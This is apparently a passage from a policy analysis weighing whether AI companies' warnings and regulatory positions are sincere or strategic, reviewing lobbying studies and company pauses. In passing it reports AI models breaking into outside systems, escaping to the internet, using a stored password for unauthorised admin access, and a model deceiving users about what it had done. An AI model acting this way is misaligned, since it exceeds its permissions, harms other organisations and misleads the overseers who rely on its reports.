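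The industry has also argued that open models should be exempt from regulation. Google told the EU that open-source software was critical to innovation and should be outside the AI Act, and the final law exempted it in most cases. A coalition that included Meta and IBM asked for similar exceptions in SB 1047. The word "open" has no settled meaning, so a company that wins such an exemption has a reason to define the word as loosely as it can.

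### What companies tell regulators in writing

US agencies often invite public comments before they write rules or guidance. Scholars worry that companies could use this process for "information capture", by submitting so much technical material that regulators come to depend on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of this idea by looking at the evidence that commenters cited.

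The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After removing duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, they had 2,664. They used a language model to find the citations, and it correctly found between 80% and 90% of those in a set of comments labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for the length of each comment.

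Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups included more than twice as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses, so firms may be relying on their associations to make legal arguments.

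Tran and colleagues also expected companies to cite their own work more than others did, because the food industry had done so in public health consultations. They found no reliable difference. Self-citation was common across all groups, and 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for more than half of it. However, 64% of the research that businesses cited from their own work had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

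The researchers found little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. That conclusion is fair, but citations are only a rough measure of information. A company might describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and those results could influence a regulator more than a long list of articles. A company that cites little may also be persuading regulators through other channels.

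A more serious limitation is that the study can't show whether companies wanted strict or weak rules. Tran and colleagues recorded what evidence each comment cited, but not what the commenter wanted the agency to do. A company asking for a licensing requirement and a company asking not to be regulated would look the same in their data if they cited the same sources.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other concerns?

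Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the complaint that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. They began by putting this "Distraction Argument" into formal steps. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation.
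- It helps companies to focus public discussion on the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

They then asked whether each effect was real, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

These studies found the argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI had risen almost eightfold since 2022, but the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. Executives were prominent in the debate because they were already wealthy and powerful. Tobacco and energy executives had dominated debates about their own industries by playing down the risks. Governor Newsom of California had signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk.

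Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from present harms. But they argue that talk of existential risk does not cause this push, because companies in most industries want to regulate themselves. They also argue that frightening people would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people usually want more of it. Events in 2026 partly support this, since the companies' warnings came in the same months as the Sanders and Casar bill and local votes to restrict data centres.

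The paper's reasoning is careful, but it contains little new evidence. A simpler explanation for an effect does not rule out a smaller contribution from talk of extinction. The main data come from a 2023 analysis by another writer, Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady, as had funding for organisations in the field. Both might have grown faster without competition from talk of extinction. The California example is also weaker now, because Newsom signed SB 53, a law mainly about catastrophic risk, eight months after the paper came out. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and would look bad if the Distraction Argument were right.

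Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments found no such distraction among readers. They are stronger evidence on public opinion, but they cannot settle Kayser-Bril's complaint, which is about governments. Testing that complaint would require tracking how much time legislators gave to each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023.

### Strict rules and weak rules compared

None of these studies contains a count of safety arguments for strict rules that can be compared with a count of other arguments for weak rules.

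| Study | Safety arguments for strict rules | Arguments for weak or voluntary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | No count; three of 17 interviews touched on competition | Most interviewees feared weak rules or none |
| AI Accountability Lab | None among 11 recurring arguments | Nearly all of the 11, which appeared in 49 of 100 articles |
| Yew and Judge | Not studied | Examples of safety research used to delay binding rules |
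| Abiri | Not studied | Examples of the race with China used against regulation |
| Tran and colleagues | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Swoboda and colleagues | Not studied | Little evidence that talk of existential risk leads to self-regulation |

The table supports the view that companies mostly want weak rules, but the evidence is less one-sided than it looks, because the researchers were mostly looking for ways industry avoids regulation. They had little reason to record the times it asked for more. For example, none of the counts includes Altman's request for a licensing agency.

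The studies are not fully independent, because Birhane and colleagues built their list of patterns partly from the work of Wei and colleagues and from Corporate Europe Observatory's reports. A tactic that appears in all three may therefore come from a single observer. The agreement between the interviews and the news articles is still some evidence, because the researchers collected them separately and neither group relied on the companies for its answers.

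Yew and Judge's examples also suggest that companies could be using safety arguments to win favourable regulation even if none of them ever wanted a strict rule. A company that asks lawmakers to wait because its tests are new is using a safety argument to get a weak rule. Critics who look only for licensing proposals will miss this use of safety arguments, which may be the more common one.

### What no study has measured

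Nobody has measured whether the companies' arguments changed AI policy. Tran and colleagues could not try, because many of the proposals in their sample have not yet led to a rule. Researchers have measured this kind of influence on other subjects, with varying results. Tran and colleagues cite work finding that businesses influence final federal rules more than other commenters do. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times an agency mentioned a public comment, it had not changed the binding text in response.

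State and European laws offer a better opportunity, because several drafts of each are public. A researcher could list every change that each company requested to SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. For each request, they could note whether it would have made the law stricter or weaker, what reason the company gave and which competitors it would have hurt. Comparing the requests with the final texts would show how often each company got what it asked for, whereas the current evidence is a collection of examples. The comparison would not prove that lobbying caused the changes, since lawmakers may have had their own reasons for making them.

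Private lobbying would be harder to study. Wei and colleagues report that in 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry, but this figure doesn't show what industry asked for. A company could ask for licences in public and exemptions in private meetings, and neither the interviews nor the news articles would reliably reveal it.

The effects of frontier AI laws on competition and safety are also unknown. None of these studies looked at whether such a law had driven a developer out of the market, discouraged investors or kept an open-weight model from being released. None compared the number or severity of AI incidents before and after a law. The laws are probably too new for these effects to be measured.

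## Can sincere concern be told apart from commercial strategy?

Outsiders can only partly tell sincere concern from commercial strategy. There is good evidence that some company leaders feared advanced AI before they had anything to sell, but much weaker evidence that this fear determines what their companies do now. Public support for regulation helps very little in telling the two apart, since companies with either motive would express it.

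### Why would a company warn about its own product?

The simplest explanation for an AI company's warnings is that its leaders believe them. They can sincerely warn about a dangerous technology and still sell it if they expect others to build it less carefully. Amodei wrote in November that he had once asked himself whether to work on AI at all, and had decided that the danger depended heavily on the choices of the people who built it. This belief is also very convenient for anyone who wants to run an AI company.

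Company leaders may be responding to their employees when they talk about danger. According to VandeHei and Allen, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe it is no longer safe to release their companies' strongest internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that the July staff letter on pacing had 1,224 signatures within a day. Few people can do this work, so a company that dismissed its employees' fears could lose them to a competitor. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. So even an executive who privately thought the danger was exaggerated would have good reason to talk about it.

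A company that expects to be regulated anyway may want to help write the rules, even if its leaders' only worry is a badly drafted law. If this were OpenAI's main motive, its support for regulation would rise and fall with the chance of legislation, and to some extent it has. In 2023 OpenAI called for licensing, in 2025 it wanted rules that would not slow it down, and in September 2026, when the public was alarmed, it called for mandatory safety rules. But its agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, so by September it also had more reason to be sincerely concerned about safety.

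Fear of lawsuits explains some warnings better than others. Companies that sell shares on Wall Street must disclose their risks, and describing a danger makes it easier to answer shareholders who later accuse them of hiding it. Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also told investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Anthropic would therefore benefit from more careful competitors even if it cared only about profit.

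A company's safety warnings can increase its legal exposure, so a company whose main worry was liability would say less about the risks. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the state's lawyers used OpenAI's own statements about existential risk against it, and wrote that the company had asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

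The last explanation is advertising. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, calls OpenAI's August training pause the latest American fashion for showing off a model's abilities. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's attack on Anthropic, lists warnings issued close to a product launch or funding round. The writer admits having no proof that the timing was deliberate. Anthropic and OpenAI released products and raised money so often in 2026 that a warning on almost any date would have fallen near a launch or a funding round. Advertising also doesn't explain why a company would voluntarily disclose an embarrassing failure, such as a new model that lies about what it has done.

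### Why support for regulation is weak evidence

All five explanations would lead a company to say it wants rules. In the week of Amodei's November essay, two AI executives spoke in favour of rules without committing their companies to anything. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation", and Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, as VandeHei and Allen report.

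An invented example shows how little such statements should change anyone's mind. Suppose a listener starts with even odds that a company is acting from strategy or from sincere concern. A strategic company would support regulation in general 80% of the time. A sincere one would do so 60% of the time, because some worried people think that laws would come too early or do more harm than good. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

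(1 ÷ 1) × (0.8 ÷ 0.6) = 4 ÷ 3

The odds move only to 4 to 3 in favour of strategy, a probability of about 57%. Five speeches would raise the odds to about 4 to 1 if each were independent evidence, but repetition adds little because the speeches probably all follow from one decision about what the company should say.

Conduct is far more informative when one kind of company would rarely choose it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sincere company would hold back a finished model 30% of the time and a strategic one 10% of the time. If the odds were 4 to 3 that a company was strategic, learning that it had held back a model would change them to 9 to 4 that it was sincere. Nobody knows the true percentages, but the example shows the value of looking for behaviour that would make little sense under one of the explanations.

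### Concern before there was a business to protect

Amodei moved into AI in 2014, hoping it would speed up medical research. By 2016 he was working on its risks, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Altman and Musk also publicly warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity before they helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015. None of them had a frontier AI company to protect at the time, so they did not invent the fear to lobby for one.

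AI company leaders' early warnings are weaker evidence of their motives today. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, Amodei said he had wanted to speak more forcefully as powerful AI came closer. But he was also becoming more outspoken as he gained a large business to protect. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1.4 billion to nearly $4.5 billion between March and July of that year. The profile found that some people in the industry saw him as a safety-minded visionary, while others saw him as a "doomer" who wanted to shut out the competition.

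Tech Trenches presents OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2 in full in 2019 as an early use of the same sales technique. Amodei led the research team behind the model at the time. OpenAI had no product on sale then, but publicity could still have helped it raise money.

### Rules that would cost the speaker most

A sincere company should support at least some rules that hurt it more than its competitors. The disclosure laws that the companies accepted before 2026 put little burden on them, but Amodei's proposed speed limit would burden Anthropic more. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's own index shows that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Having to wait before using each new model to help build the next would interrupt that work, while companies further behind could keep learning from models already on the market.

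The same law might also burden companies trying to catch the leaders. Tech Trenches argues that the fixed cost of tests and evaluators would weigh most on them.

Anthropic's support for export controls is just as ambiguous. Amodei says that it has caused problems with partners the company depends on, and that Anthropic gives up sales by refusing customers under Chinese control, even those operating through other countries. Both hurt its business, but the controls also hold back the developers of the cheapest competing models.

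A company's support for a rule that would hurt its business is better evidence of sincerity if the rule has a chance of passing. Congress has shown little sign of enacting the speed limit, so a company could endorse it without expecting to be bound by it. Amodei also says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. If Anthropic's letters to legislators confirm this, they would be stronger evidence than the November essay, because SB 53 became law.

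### What the companies say to different audiences

A company that used fear as a tool might warn of disaster in public and ask for milder rules in private. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, partly fits this pattern. It set a much higher bar for blocking a model than Amodei's public proposals, and it overrode some state laws that he later wanted to keep. Tech Trenches considers the private version the better guide to what Anthropic wants. But companies often show legislators the bill they think can pass and publish the one they would prefer. Within days of the leak, one of Anthropic's policy staff also said the company would change the wording on state laws, though the leak may have prompted that decision.

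Anthropic has also played down the danger when writing to lawmakers, which a company trying to frighten them would not do. After its models had broken into outside systems during tests, it wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the models had bad goals. It later retreated from this position. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, included the letter in a list of Anthropic's failings that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The letter looks like an attempt to avoid blame, a common commercial motive but not the one David T alleged.

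Anthropic gave investors and the public somewhat different reasons for its training delay. In its October prospectus, the company listed the delay among its business risks and said the purpose was to prevent theft of its model weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. By 30 November, Amodei was also presenting the delay as time to improve alignment. The two accounts are compatible, but the earlier one makes the delay look more like an effort to protect trade secrets.

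Changes to old promises are harder to excuse. In 2023 Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to define the fourth level before its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections before it had published the detailed warning tests for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the new version did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

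According to Calvin, the third version of the policy also dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not show that the risk was under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. People can honestly change their minds about rules they wrote early, but both changes made it easier to keep releasing models.

### What OpenAI gave up

The most revealing evidence of a company's motives is what it gives up voluntarily, with no promise of regulation in return. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June does not qualify, because an export order led to it. Nor does OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, which Fortune says the government forced on the company.

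On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company acted after the Hugging Face break-in and after finding that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune, *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*).

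OpenAI had other reasons to pause. According to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), its internal rules required stronger safeguards before work on Astra could resume. Ignoring those rules after one break-in would have looked bad in court after a second. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported suspicions that the announcement was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders could not easily tell whether these suspicions were right. Altman said that a new model would still appear soon and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 came out in September and sold well.

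OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a model in training exploited a network error to reach the internet. This time it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's account by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

During that halt, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and tended to proceed with tasks without asking permission. A company whose customers let AI agents use their files and accounts has a commercial reason not to sell such a model. Altman said the model would not have been good for users and called the decision part of the normal course of business. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the underlying base model, which would preserve part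 of its investment.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases. It could afford the delays less easily than Anthropic could. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed near $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, almost 20% below its own forecast.

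### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners for defence against cyberattacks. In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that it would have been "much more economically rational" to release the model to everyone, and that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

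The restriction also had commercial advantages. Anthropic did not have enough computing power to meet demand, so it might have struggled to serve a large new model to every customer. Withholding a model also stops competitors from learning from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the Americans, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. And if a customer had used Mythos for a major cyberattack, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and angry regulators.

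The six-week training delay Amodei announced on 30 November is less convincing evidence of sincere concern. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the work is finished, though even this critic believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. Amodei also said the delay and the 14-day hold demonstrated Anthropic's belief in the principles he wanted Congress to enact, so they were partly an argument for a law.

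Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If the pause lasts, it could become the most expensive of the company's measures. The share price jumped on the day, but that is weak evidence of how investors judged the cost, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy.

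An older case may be more informative, because it apparently became public only months later. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were rushing to release their own models. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that he told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. The delay did the company little harm, but Amodei could not have known that when he agreed to it.

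Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are a continuing commercial disadvantage because they block legitimate scientists too. Amodei says competitors use this to sell their own, more permissive models. The filters also reduce Anthropic's legal risk, but customers can see for themselves that they exist.

### How much did it cost?

The companies have not published these costs, so any estimate depends on assumptions. 刘 reports that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, which implies spending of about $209 million a day. Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third.

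| Decision | Rough cost | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in August | $290 million | A tenth of its spending was wasted |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause in September | $230 million | The same |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | At most about $1 billion by the end of November | The missing model explains OpenAI's whole shortfall, which grew steadily over two months |
| Restricting Mythos | $1.2 billion | General release would have added 10% to second-quarter sales |
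| Anthropic's six-week training delay | $800 million | The next model comes out six weeks late and would have raised sales by 10% |
| Anthropic's 14-day hold | A little over a day of research per model | Each new model speeds up research by 10% compared with the last |

Any of these figures could be several times too high or too low. The figure for GPT-6.1 Astra is probably too high, because the Journal's sources blamed the shortfall on a cool reception for GPT-6.2. OpenAI's new monitoring may eventually cost more than its pauses, since it adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

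The six-week delay would look much more expensive if it left machines idle. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Six weeks at that rate would cost about $4.3 billion. But Anthropic can use the machines for research or rent them to customers during the delay.

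On these assumptions, no single decision cost more than about 3% of a year's sales at the time. That is a lot of money, but a company might spend it to protect its reputation or to strengthen its case for a law. The decisions are therefore some evidence of sincerity. The evidence is better for Anthropic, which held back Mythos before any public disaster, than for OpenAI, which paused after its own agents had attacked another company. thezvi thinks that Anthropic's sacrifices were substantial, but also that other considerations forced it to act in several cases.

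### Mixed motives

Most people who run a company want it to do well and also have beliefs about what is right. A delay that stops thieves from taking a model's weights protects a trade secret and keeps a dangerous tool away from criminals, and an executive may care about both. People involved in the same company also have different aims. A researcher may be terrified of the next model while a lobbyist tries to keep compliance costs low and a shareholder wants faster growth.

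The more useful question is how much profit a company would give up for safety when it cannot have both. So far Anthropic has given up perhaps a few per cent of a year's sales at a time. Nobody knows what it would do if choosing safety meant losing its place among the leading AI companies, or its ability to pay for the computing it has promised to buy.

Sincere people can cause regulatory capture without lying. Suppose a company's leaders believe that AI is dangerous and that their company is more careful than its competitors. They will conclude that the world is safer if their company stays ahead. According to Calvin, Anthropic commented after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place". The leaders will then ask for rules based on their own methods, which they know and trust. Officials who depend on the company for technical knowledge may agree, and the resulting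 law may shut out a competitor whose different methods are just as safe.

That would be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, and probably under Carpenter and Moss's stricter one, which requires deliberate action but not dishonesty. A sincere executive may even lobby more effectively, because officials who look for a hidden motive will not find one.

### Motive and truth

A company's bad motive for warning about AI risk would not show that the risk is unreal. Smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. If a leaked email showed an AI executive calling existential risk a useful lobbying tool, people should trust that executive less, but the size of the risk would not change.

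Some of the evidence for the danger comes from outside the companies. 刘 reports that in August, Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test, and had behaved in ways that might have been deceptive. The institute is a government body and does not sell AI models. Its finding falls far short of proving existential risk, but its validity does not depend on what Altman or Amodei hopes to gain from it.

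A sincere warning can still be wrong. Amodei's early interest in AI risk is a reason to believe that he means what he says, but his forecast that AI agents will be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months needs its own evidence.

Motive matters most for claims that only the speaker can check, and AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. They have reason to exaggerate their models' abilities when they want investment, and their safeguards when they want to release something. Admissions that hurt the company are easier to believe. For example, NDTV reports that Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that four of its models got into real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours, and that one of them used a stored password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system.
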